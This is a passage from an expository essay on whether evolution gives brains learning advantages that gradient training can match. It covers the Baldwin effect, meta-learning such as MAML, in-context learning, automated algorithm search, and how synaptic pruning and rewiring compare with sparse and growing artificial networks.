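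## Does an evolved starting point speed up learning, and can training supply one?

The networks that Shuvaev and colleagues grew from compressed genomes began with useful abilities, but when trained on photographs, they improved no faster than networks that started with random weights. A newborn brain may also inherit starting connections that do little at birth but make learning quick. Selection can favour such connections even though nothing an animal learns enters its genes.

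### One good setting in a million

In the 1890s the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and two other scientists independently proposed that learning can guide evolution. Animals that can learn a useful skill are more likely to survive, and over many generations their descendants may inherit parts of the skill instead of having to learn them. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, although *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* points out that the name covers more than one effect.

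Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism has 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in a small network. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it for the organism to set by learning. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are correct, so 19 correct connections give no benefit. The connections can be set in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million.

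*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) describes the simulation in detail. The simulation starts with 1,000 organisms. On average, half of their genes are learnable, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. An organism learns by setting all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if the network works. Its fitness is 20 if it was born with the perfect network and 1 if it never succeeds. Otherwise, its fitness is 1 plus 19 times the fraction of its 1,000 tries left unused.

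Learning gives credit for being partly right. The table shows the average fitness of organisms with no wrong genes, calculated from this formula.

| Learnable genes | Right genes | Average tries needed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 5 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 15 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Without learning, every organism except the perfect one has a fitness of 1, so selection can't favor any organism over another until a perfect one appears by chance. If each gene were right or wrong with equal probability, a population of 1,000 would produce a perfect organism about every 1,000 generations. With learning, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, and on average about one in six of those finds the good setting within 1,000 tries. A successful learner therefore appears about every second generation,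 even before selection has any effect. Its offspring are more likely than most to find the good setting too, and each additional right gene then raises fitness.

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, leaving about 55 per cent of genes right and 45 per cent learnable. By then the simulation has used 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million possible settings. But together those organisms have made up to 20 million tries, so learning reduces the number of organisms needed, not the number of tries. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a try takes an animal much less effort than producing another animal would.

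Cooperation, like learning, can give credit for a partial solution. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by putting organisms into groups of four and counting a group as fit if, for each gene, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16 out of 20.

### How much does learning help evolution?

Hinton and Nowlan believed their problem was practically impossible without learning, because a perfect organism would lose its combination of genes when it mated. Santos and colleagues showed that this was wrong. A perfect organism has 20 times the usual fitness, and about one in 19 of its matings with a random partner produces perfect offspring, so its type can spread. In populations of 1,000 where half the genes started right and half wrong, the perfect genotype took over in 17 per cent of cases. In populations of about 10,000, it almost always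 did. Learning therefore seems to reduce the amount of search evolution needs more than it expands what evolution can find.

However, those populations started with twice as many right genes as Hinton and Nowlan's. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) returned to the original proportions and estimated that, without learning, the perfect genotype would take over about once in 11 million runs. With learning, it took over in 17 per cent of runs, nearly two million times as often. If right genes were already common and learnable ones rare, learning slightly lowered the perfect genotype's chance of taking over.

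Fontanari and Santos also found that the 1987 simulation had shown only half of the Baldwin effect. Selection removed the wrong genes but left many learnable ones, because an organism with five learnable genes is only 3 per cent less fit than one born with the whole solution. In the runs where the whole solution did become innate, it took about 2,000 generations on average. Allowing each organism around 250 tries instead of 1,000 would have made this outcome more likely, because easy learning weakens the pressure to inherit the answer.

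Real learning methods show the same trade-off. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork evolved the starting weights of 200 small networks, each with a 490-bit genome, that learned to recognise five letters. Giving every network 20 training examples before selection roughly doubled the performance of the evolutionary search, but giving them 500 made evolution slower than it was with no learning. After 500 examples every network could recognise the letters, so selection no longer favoured the better genomes. Giving networks different amounts of training worked best, because those with little training still needed good genes to perform well.

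It is uncertain whether the full effect matters in nature. Santos and colleagues describe dark-eyed juncos, small songbirds whose flexible breeding season may have helped them settle in coastal California. Nobody had shown that the birds' new breeding season later became innate, and the researchers knew of no other clear example.

### Selecting networks for how well they learn

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, applied selection to networks that learn by gradient descent, a procedure they called evolutionary conditioning. In each generation, they briefly trained every network and measured its performance. The next generation inherited the best performers' starting weights, with small random changes. They discarded the trained weights, so selection could act only on how well a network learned.

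The procedure did not improve raw performance. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the conditioned networks kept the pole up for an average of 5 time steps after 2,000 generations, compared with 7 for untrained networks. Gradient descent alone and selection alone both reached the maximum of 1,000 steps. Still, the conditioned networks had picked up something about the task, since in randomly chosen situations they pushed the cart in the same direction as fully trained networks more often than expected by chance.

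On the other task, a network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations of conditioning, the loss stayed flat or rose. Midler and Pan Vazquez then trained networks from different generations until they had learned the facts. An unconditioned network needed 1,597 passes through the data, while one conditioned for 4,000 generations needed 148.

The networks also learned in a different order. Ordinary networks first learn to separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and finally one bird from another, but the most heavily conditioned networks showed no such stages.

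With 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes of training for each network, conditioning took about 40 million passes. At a saving of 1,449 passes each time, a network would have to learn the task from scratch more than 27,000 times to make up for them. Evolution can spread this kind of initial computation over every member of a species, as engineers can over every copy of a model.

The journal eLife published two reviews with the preprint, and one reviewer asked for a control in which networks repeatedly receive brief training and random changes without any selection. The random changes may explain much of the result. The starting weights were between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 generations of noise would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.63, eleven times the original spread. Larger starting weights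 can make this kind of network learn faster and skip the usual stages, and Midler and Pan Vazquez observed both.

The same reviewer objected to conditioning a network on a single task and then testing it on that task. Evolution prepares animals for many tasks, so a better experiment would condition the network on a range of tasks and test it on a different one. The reviewer also doubted that a genome could pass on a full set of weights, which the genomic bottleneck rules out for a human brain.

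The other reviewer considered the method a rediscovery. Hinton and Nowlan had already selected organisms for what they could learn, and at least two later projects had evolved starting weights for networks trained by gradient descent. The reviewer also thought the results might depend heavily on the amount of training per generation. With no training, the procedure becomes ordinary selection, which did well on both tasks, so raw performance must improve at some point as training is reduced toward zero.

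### Letting gradients run the outer loop

The reviewer's main comparison was with model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. MAML also searches for a starting point from which training works quickly, but it uses gradient descent for the outer loop as well as the inner one. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, describe the procedure:

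1. Choose several tasks at random from a family of related tasks.
2. For each task, copy the starting parameters and train the copy for one or a few steps on a few examples.
3. Measure the trained copy's loss on new examples of the same task.
4. Compute how that loss would change if the starting parameters were slightly different, and adjust them to lower it.

A network with a single parameter *w* shows why this differs from ordinary training. Suppose the loss on task A is *w*², which is lowest at 0, and the loss on task B is 4(*w* − 10)², which is lowest at 10. The inner loop takes one gradient step with a step size of 0.1.

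| Starting point | Total loss before learning | Total loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 8, found by ordinary training on both tasks | 80 | 41.6 |
| *w* = 2, found by MAML | 260 | 12.8 |

Task B has steep slopes, so one learning step covers four-fifths of the distance to its solution, while one step on task A covers only a fifth. MAML therefore starts near the solution to A and relies on learning to get close to the solution to B. This starting point is better for learning, even though it is more than three times as bad as the other one before learning begins. So if a conditioned network performs poorly before it learns a task, that is not evidence against its having a useful starting point.

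To adjust the starting point, MAML must calculate how far the trained parameter moves for each unit the starting parameter moves. That distance is 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B, and it depends on how quickly the slope changes. Backpropagation can compute this second-order information, but this becomes impractical when the inner loop is long.

Fernando and colleagues replaced step 4 with selection. Their method creates many variants of the starting parameters, trains each variant on several tasks, and gives the best learners more offspring. As in the Baldwin effect, the offspring inherit their parent's starting parameters from before training. The outer loop needs no gradient, so the inner loop can be any length. Evolution can also adjust settings that have no gradient, such as a choice between separate options.

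They compared both methods on sine waves of different heights and positions. A network had to reproduce each wave after five gradient steps on ten points. The evolved networks did about as well as MAML's, although MAML needed less data in simple cases. Before any training, the evolved network already produced a sine wave, and the five steps adjusted it to fit the points. No fixed network could solve this task, because the right wave was different in every lifetime. Selection therefore favoured a good starting point for learning and did not replace learning with a fixed response.

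The researchers then evolved a simulated cheetah that had to learn to run forwards or backwards within 30 simulated seconds. They compared passing on starting weights with passing on learned weights, the second of which is impossible in biology. Cheetahs that inherited starting weights learned to run in both directions, but those that inherited learned weights could only run backwards. Inheriting learned weights worked better when the task was to reach a target speed that rose slightly each time, because the last solution was nearly right for the next task. Discarding learned weights between generations is therefore an advantage when tasks vary a lot.

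These experiments show that gradient descent can serve as the outer loop, at least on small problems. *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (Grimmer) argues that the two outer loops also optimise for the same thing. In its model, a young bird faces a series of predators, and each failure to recognise one carries a small chance of death. If that chance is 1 per cent, a bird that fails 50 times has a 61 per cent chance of surviving childhood, and one that fails 10 times has a 90 per cent chance. Selection therefore favours birds that perform well throughout learning, not only at the end. MAML++, a later version of MAML, also optimises performance throughout learning.

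Grimmer also shows that a lineage moves towards this goal by a noisy form of gradient ascent. Like the earlier equivalence for a single network, this proof assumes small mutations and a genome made of continuous numbers. It also doesn't account for how inefficient it is to follow a gradient without computing it.

A genome is too small to specify every starting weight, but an outer loop can work by adjusting far fewer numbers. *Evolutionary Optimization of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks that learn to solve equations from physics. Evolution adjusts only 38 numbers, most of which set the average and spread of groups of starting weights. Each network draws its starting weights at random from those distributions.

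### Training in a preference for simple rules

A useful inherited bias might favour some kinds of rule over others. McCoy and Griffiths tried to build such a bias into a network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis, and updates those probabilities as it sees data. Bayesian models can learn from a few examples, but they become too slow on large collections of ordinary text.

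McCoy and Griffiths started with a prior over artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior gives higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. They generated thousands of languages from this prior and used MAML to find starting weights from which a network could learn each language quickly. They tested the network on 56 new languages.

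A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner, but the network with the distilled bias came close to the Bayesian learner. That network took at most 2.5 minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

The researchers then trained the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. When the network had all the text, the bias hardly mattered. Perplexity was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for a standard network. The bias helped more when text was scarce, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words. The network with the bias also handled repeated structures better, such as "the book on the chair in the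 room by the kitchen".

Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that McCoy and Griffiths gave their network a good starting point, not a prior. A prior keeps influencing a Bayesian learner throughout learning, whereas ordinary training can move a network away from any starting point. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the smaller sets of examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it overfitted on all 56 languages.

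They also tested whether the network had learned the rules. In one language, each string is a run of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original test, which covered only the 25 most frequent strings. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As, while the Bayesian learner had found a rule that works for any number. Training on 100,000 examples raised the network's limit to only 45.

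If the criticism is right, starting weights still speed up learning, but they may not be able to supply lasting constraints. If evolution gave the brain such constraints, such as innate rewards or limits on which connections can form, they would continue to guide learning after the starting connections had changed. Engineers can also add lasting constraints by changing the loss or the architecture, but MAML's search for starting weights does not add them.

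### How pretraining creates a learner

Pretraining can produce an inner loop that no engineer designed. Suppose a story mentions Queen Orla, and the network must later predict the name that follows "Queen". Other stories have other queens, so storing "Orla" in the parameters would hardly help. Looking back through the text and copying the name reduces the loss more. Similarly, a network can better predict a list of English words with their French translations if it recognises the pattern and continues it. After enough documents, each with its own names and patterns, gradient descent has built circuits that extract rules from the preceding text.

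Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one such circuit in 2022. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. The circuit forms fairly suddenly during training, at about the same time as the model gets much better at using earlier text.

The training data also matters. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that small networks learned from their prompts when the data contained many rare categories, whose examples tended to appear close together. With only a few categories, the networks memorised them instead. Natural language has these properties, because most words are rare but tend to recur within a document.

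In the same year, Shivam Garg and colleagues demonstrated this without any human text. They trained networks from random weights on prompts containing input-output pairs, with a new random linear rule relating inputs to outputs in each prompt. Given enough pairs from an unfamiliar rule, a network predicted the next output about as accurately as the standard statistical method for fitting such rules. Gradient descent can therefore turn a random network into a fast learner without any biological inheritance, although this learner handles only a narrow family of rules.

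Later work has found limits to this kind of learning:

- **Unfamiliar kinds of rule.** In 2023 Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks on several families of functions. The networks were good at working out which family a prompt came from, but did badly on functions outside those families.
- **Changes between examples and test.** In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), Adrian de Wynter concluded that models do learn from prompts, but that their accuracy varies widely between similar tasks and can drop when the test differs from the examples.
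- **Making the learning last.** Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2025 that models often drew more flexible conclusions from facts in a prompt than from the same facts learned by fine-tuning. From a prompt that says A is B's mother, for example, a model can easily infer that B is A's child. What a model learns from a prompt is lost when the prompt ends, and moving it into the parameters can lose some of that flexibility.

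Current models score highly on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that the first limit is less severe than it was, probably in part because training now covers more kinds of tasks.

It is unclear how the size of this outer loop compares with evolution's. Grimmer estimates that a single line of human descent has heard about 730 billion words over the past 100,000 years, assuming 20,000 words a day. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Qwen3 on about 27 trillion words. Grimmer suggests that researchers should restrict only the inner loop to what a child hears and allow unlimited data in the outer loop, which BabyLM's rules forbid.

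But 730 billion words is a poor measure of how much evolution could have put into our genes about language. A span of 100,000 years is only about 4,000 generations. Selection could have added about 4,000 bits in that time at Worden's limit of one bit per generation, or about 300 kilobytes at Hledík and colleagues' figure of 600 bits per generation. The small amount that selection did add may still have been well chosen, since it had to help people learn any human language.

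### Inheriting through human text

Language models may also benefit from human evolution through their training data, most of which people wrote. This text contains the categories that people find natural, the explanations that satisfied them and the results of centuries of thought. A network can learn some of these from the text without repeating human evolution. If this inheritance is essential, gradient-based training should do much worse without human data.

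Starting from random weights does not make a program worse at board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights, learned only by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. Few real-life problems provide feedback that is so reliable and easy to get.

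Even for language, artificial data can supply part of a useful starting point. Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a billion parameters first on artificial strings of nested and overlapping brackets, then on ordinary text. It reached the same loss as a network trained only on ordinary text, with about a third less training in total. McCoy and Griffiths's artificial languages gave a similar benefit when English text was scarce. But these gains are modest, and the networks still needed human text to learn the language itself.

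Text also passes on some abilities much better than others. People write down mathematical proofs but rarely describe how they keep their balance, because they don't know how they do it. This fits the slower progress of robots. Text also records what people have learned but contains only indirect evidence of the rules by which their brains learned it, which helps explain why models with encyclopaedic knowledge can still need many examples to acquire a new skill.

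### Engineers and algorithms as the outer loop

Engineers can supply learning rules and architectures by trying many designs and keeping those that work. This resembles natural selection, except that people choose the variations deliberately and can combine good ideas from unrelated projects. This approach has been effective. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. That figure includes gains from better use of data and model size as well as from new architectures.

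Grimmer considers this approach incomplete because engineers still write the learning rule by hand. Richard Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods which improve with more computation eventually beat those that rely on human expertise. Grimmer argues that, by the same reasoning, a computer should search for the learning rule too.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with DiscoRL, a system in which a network acts as the learning rule. The network takes a game-playing agent's experience as input and produces targets towards which the agent adjusts its predictions and its choice of actions. Many agents learn many games this way, and an outer loop adjusts the rule so that the agents earn more reward after learning. The outer loop computes gradients for these adjustments by backpropagating through the agents' updates.

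The learning rule that DiscoRL found from 57 Atari video games beat the leading human-designed rules on those games. It worked well on games not used in the search, and it improved when the search covered more varied environments. This is some of the strongest evidence that gradient-based training can find general ways of learning, not only good starting weights. But engineers chose the agents' architecture and the broad form of the rule, and the agents needed far more practice than people do.

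Other systems search by a form of selection. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs and uses a language model to improve them. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best ones serve as examples for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one of the operations used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut the models' total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method.

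AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search whose mutations come from a language model trained on human code with gradient descent. The model proposes changes that are likely to work, so the search can make large changes that would almost always fail if they were made at random. It can also change a program's structure, which has no gradient.

In 2026, Zun Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended this approach to learning algorithms. They used AlphaEvolve to rewrite algorithms that learn to play games such as poker, and some of the new versions beat the best human-designed ones in most of their tests. An AI system called Qiushi Engine produced the leading entry on BabyLM's smallest track. That entry also improved on the baseline, but the network still did not come close to learning as efficiently as a child.

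All of these searches need a score that a computer can calculate quickly, such as speed, game points or prediction loss. It is harder to score a network on how well it will learn over many years. Evolution selected animals by how they fared over their whole lives, which is reliable but extremely slow. An automated search has to use shorter tests, so it may favour designs that learn quickly at first over those that learn most in the end.

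### Does borrowing concede the point?

Someone who thinks evolution gives human brains an advantage could reply that these methods also depend on evolution. People wrote the text, chose the tasks and built the automated searches, and their brains are products of natural selection. On this view, if networks need all this help, evolution must have supplied something that gradient descent could not find alone.

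The reply is right about the value of evolution's results. It also corrects a common comparison that treats a child as inheriting its ancestors' experience but a network as starting from nothing. A model trained on human text also inherits experience from the people who wrote it, so a fair account of what it took to produce the model would include part of what it took to produce those people.

But a learner can need a result without needing the process that produced it. A student who learns calculus from a textbook benefits from Newton's work, but this doesn't show that the student could never have discovered calculus, or that only someone like Newton could use it. To show that some abilities are out of reach for gradient training, a defender of the human advantage would have to identify a useful one that training could neither discover by itself nor acquire from people. AlphaGo Zero and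 DiscoRL are evidence against such a limit in the areas where researchers have removed most of the human help. Nobody has run a comparable test for general intelligence, and nobody could if it took as much computation as evolution did.

The argument is stronger for abilities that nobody has yet borrowed, such as the ability of Wood's chicks to separate an object from its background. No text explains how the chick's brain does this. Engineers would have to find the mechanism by studying the brain, or set up an outer loop with enough varied worlds for a similar ability to emerge.

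## What does a brain gain by rewiring itself as it grows?

A chick's brain takes three weeks to form in the egg, and the chick's ability to separate an object from its background must come from how the brain forms or from what it does soon afterwards. Engineers usually fix a network's layout before training starts, but a brain builds its layout while its neurons are already active, and a human brain keeps adding and removing connections for decades. Rewiring itself as it grows might lead a brain to networks that training cannot find, or it might only be a more efficient way to reach networks that training could also find.

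### Neurons and their first connections

In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reports that estimates of the number of neurons in a human brain range from 61 to 99 billion, and argues that the evidence does not justify the usual figure of 86 billion. About 16 billion are in the cortex. Most of these are produced between the ninth and sixteenth weeks after conception, according to *The autistic brain in the context of normal neurodevelopment* (2015), so the cortex gains nearly 4,000 neurons a second during that period. New neurons then migrate outwards. The first to arrive form the deep layers of the cortex, and later ones travel past them to form the upper layers. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, keeps producing neurons into infancy.

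Each neuron grows an axon, the fibre that carries its signals to other cells. The axon's tip has receptors for molecules that attract or repel it, and these steer it towards its target. In the 1940s Roger Sperry showed that this steering depends little on whether the result is useful. He cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The axons grew back to their original targets, and for the rest of their lives the frogs lunged downwards at food above them.

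### Practice before the eyes open

Chemical signals create a rough map of the retina in the brain's visual areas, and neural activity then sharpens it. This activity begins before the animal can see, when waves of firing sweep across the retina. In mice, the waves start a few days before birth and continue until about the time the eyes open, two weeks after birth. They occur about once a minute for much of this period, according to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* (2025).

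A wave reaches neighbouring retinal cells at nearly the same time and distant cells later. Suppose three axons connect to one neuron in the brain, two from neighbouring retinal cells and one from a cell far away. The two neighbours fire together and make the neuron fire, which strengthens their connections. The third usually fires when the neuron is silent, so its connection weakens. After many waves, the neuron responds to one small patch of the retina.

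The waves matter for only some features. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) examined mice with greatly reduced waves and mice reared in the dark. Cells in the retina still developed their normal preferences for lines at particular angles. Reduced waves did disturb these preferences in the superior colliculus, a visual centre that receives signals from the retina.

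*On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (2021) treats this spontaneous activity as inborn training material. This makes efficient use of a small genome, because encoding a wave generator takes far less information than listing the connections that the waves will refine.

### Too many synapses, then fewer

Children have many more synapses than adults. In *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011) counted spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses form, in the brains of people who had died at ages from a few days to 91 years. In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, spine density in childhood was two to three times the adult level. It began to fall at around age seven to nine and kept falling until about 30. The earlier study that had led neuroscientists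 to think this pruning ended in adolescence included only one brain from anyone aged between 15 and 32.

Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex*, provide a comparison with other primates.

| | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass at birth, compared with adult | 70% | 36–56% (all great apes) | 25% |
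| Synapse density peaks | 3 months | 3–5 years | About 5 years |
| Density reaches adult level | End of adolescence | About 10 years | About 30 years |

The late peak is therefore not unique to humans and probably evolved before our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The long decline may be more distinctive of humans, but the comparison is uncertain because few young chimpanzee brains were available and the studies counted synapses in different ways.

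In the 1970s, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin proposed what became the usual explanation, that activity determines which synapses survive. Pruning would then be a form of selection within a single brain. Synapse counts from dead brains cannot confirm this, because they show how many synapses remained but not which ones were lost. They also don't show that a brain losing synapses overall still forms new ones.

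### Why human neurons take so long

Human cortical neurons take about ten times as long to mature as those of mice, even outside a human brain. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini et al., 2024) reports that human neurons transplanted into mouse brains need nine months to develop adult-like shapes and connections, while transplanted mouse neurons need four weeks. The researchers traced part of the delay to proteins that control how tightly cells package their DNA. These proteins hold back the genes for maturity and disappear only gradually. When they disabled 21 candidate genes one at a time, 12 of the changes made young neurons more active than usual for their age.

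Genes found only in humans also slow the process. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (Libé-Philippot, 2025) describes experiments on two of them, SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C. Human neurons with reduced activity of these genes were transplanted into mice, and after 18 months they had as many synapses as the neurons of a child aged five to ten. *A human-specific microRNA controls the timing of excitatory synaptogenesis* (Soutschek, Lo Bianco and colleagues, 2026) identifies a short RNA molecule that also slows the process, and that cells produce in humans but apparently not in chimpanzees. Blocking it gave young neurons more synapses but left them with simpler branches later. Only four DNA letters separate the human version of the molecule's gene from those of other apes. At two bits a letter, that is eight bits, which even the strictest speed limit on selection would allow in eight generations.

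Whether slowness itself improves learning is harder to establish. Libé-Philippot reports that mice with the human SRGAP2 genes learn better, but their neurons also form more connections, so either the slowness or the extra connections could be responsible. The main argument for slowness is that a brain whose wiring settles at 30 has time to adapt it to a language, schooling and an occupation, while a macaque's brain has no comparable opportunity.

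### How far can experience change the plan?

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut for several months. When they reopened it, the kittens could barely see with it, and nearly all the neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The same procedure had much less effect on adult cats. Their experiment was the classic demonstration of a critical period, a stretch of early life in which experience has an unusually large and lasting effect on the brain. Such periods seem to open before inhibitory circuits mature and close as those circuits begin to restrain change.

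In a more drastic experiment, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed patches that responded most to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and its internal connections came to resemble those of visual cortex. The ferrets could use this cortex to see. They could still distinguish lights from sounds after researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on that side, but lost most of this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

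*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) disputes the common conclusion that young cortex can take on almost any job. Most neurons in a kitten's visual cortex receive signals from both eyes from the start, so closing one eye only had to strengthen existing connections. Visual and auditory cortex share much of their basic circuitry, and the behavioural test required the ferrets to detect a light, not to judge the angle of a line. Natural injuries also suggest limits, since babies who have a stroke around birth often remain disabled for life. Some develop normal language, but they use areas of the right hemisphere that mirror the damaged ones on the left, and those areas are active during language in healthy people too.

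This argument against unlimited flexibility is convincing, but the connections within the ferrets' cortex did change, even though no one operated on it. The experiments are consistent with a brain that inherits a few types of general circuit, with incoming signals determining the details. Engineers do something similar when they use one architecture for images and sound, and a fixed architecture with trainable weights already has this kind of flexibility.

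### Can rewiring reach what weight changes cannot?

A brain can grow a connection between two neurons that had none, whereas weight changes can only adjust connections that exist. This gives rewiring a larger space to search only if the network being trained starts without some of the possible connections. A missing connection is equivalent to one of strength zero, so a network with every possible connection already contains all the sparser ones that rewiring could produce from the same neurons. Spare neurons can stand in for those that a growing network would add.

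A fixed network that connected each of a brain's 10¹¹ neurons to every other would be impossibly large. It would need 10²² connections, 100 million times as many as the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. Imitating a living brain wouldn't require most of them, because rewiring is mostly local. Armen Stepanyants, Patrick Hof and Dmitri Chklovskii estimated in 2002 that synapses occupy 12 to 34 per cent of the places where an axon passes close enough to another neuron's branches to form one. A fixed network would therefore need three to eight times as many connections as the brain to include all of these places, and more to allow for longer-distance growth.

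The same estimate shows how much information wiring can hold. If synapses occupy a fifth of the possible places, recording which ones takes about 0.72 bits per place, or 3.6 bits per synapse. Recording a synapse's strength on an eight-level scale takes 3 bits. Local rewiring therefore roughly doubles what a given number of synapses can store, but a fixed network can store as much if it is larger.

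Rewiring can help a neuron find useful inputs when it has room for only some of the possible connections. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 possible inputs, of which only ten matter, and room for 1,000 connections. A fixed random choice would include one useful input on average, and all ten about once in ten billion tries. Adjusting the strengths of those connections can't add the missing inputs. If the neuron instead drops 300 useless connections in every round and tries 300 others at random, it will find all ten useful inputs in about 85 rounds without exceeding its limit. A neuron with all 10,000 connections could use gradients to find the useful inputs sooner, but it would need ten times the memory.

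Slopes can also guide rewiring. Even a missing connection has a slope, which measures how much the loss would change if the connection became slightly stronger than zero. Structural change therefore doesn't have to be a blind search, though biological neurons have no known way to compute these slopes exactly.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* argues that gradient descent needs far more parameters than the final function requires, because the extra ones help it leave poor regions, and counts this excess as a defect. The extra parameters do use memory, but they are also the reason a fixed network can do without rewiring, since they provide the routes out of those regions that growth would otherwise have to create.

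### Artificial networks that remove and regrow connections

In 2020 Utku Evci and colleagues at Google introduced RigL, a method that trains a network with most of its connections missing. It periodically removes the weakest connections and adds the missing ones with the steepest gradients. The table shows results on ImageNet, which has a thousand image categories, for an image-recognition network with 80 per cent of its connections removed.

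| Network | Images correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Sparse, random wiring that never changes | 70.6% |
| Smaller ordinary network with as many parameters | 72.1% |
| Sparse, regrows connections at random | 72.9% |
| Sparse, regrows by slope (RigL) | 74.6% |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6% |
| Full network | 76.8% |

Rewiring clearly helps when connections are scarce. With the longer training, the rewired sparse network nearly matched the full network, but it also used about as much computation. Evci and colleagues found a reason for the benefit. Networks with fixed sparse wiring had become stuck, and paths to better solutions had to cross regions of high loss. When the researchers allowed paths to use all the missing connections, they found some along which the loss fell almost steadily. Rewiring lets a sparse network take such paths, which a full network can take without rewiring.

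Brains start with more synapses than they need and remove some, which is closer to ordinary pruning than to growing a network from too few connections. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed in 2018 that small image networks contain "winning tickets", subnetworks with a tenth to a fifth of the connections that can learn as well as the full network when trained from their original starting weights. But they had to train the full network first to find these subnetworks, so the discovery did not reduce the computation needed for training.

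Later work has extended both ideas to language. In 2025 Tian Jin and colleagues compared many schedules for pruning language models during pretraining. The best began pruning a quarter of the way through the training computation and stopped at three-quarters. The final loss depended on the average number of parameters during training, so a pruned model did about as well as one that had kept that average size throughout. The pruned model needed less computation to run afterwards, but it had not learned more from the same amount of training computation. Yingtao Zhang and colleagues reported a more favourable result that year. Their method regrows connections based on the pattern of existing ones, without using gradients. In two translation tasks, networks with 5 per cent of the usual connections outperformed full ones, though the models were small by current standards.

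Sparse networks can need fewer operations than dense ones, but current chips often run them no faster because the chips are designed for regular blocks of numbers. In a brain, an absent synapse takes up no space and uses no energy. Brains therefore save more through sparsity than engineers can today, but this difference comes from the hardware.

### Artificial networks that grow

Growing a network during training can save computation because the early steps require less of it while the network is small. In 2024 Wenyu Du and colleagues trained a shallow language model briefly, stacked copies of its layers to make a deeper one, and continued training. The grown model, which had seven billion parameters, needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model of that size reached after 300 billion.

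Growth can also change what a network learns. In the same year, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues at Google grew language models in stages by copying their middle layers. These models solved more reasoning problems than ordinary models that predicted text equally well or slightly better. Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues (2025) found that the later layers of ordinary models contribute relatively little to the output and that grown models make better use of theirs, which may explain the difference. These results are some of the best evidence that growing a network gives it a useful inductive bias.

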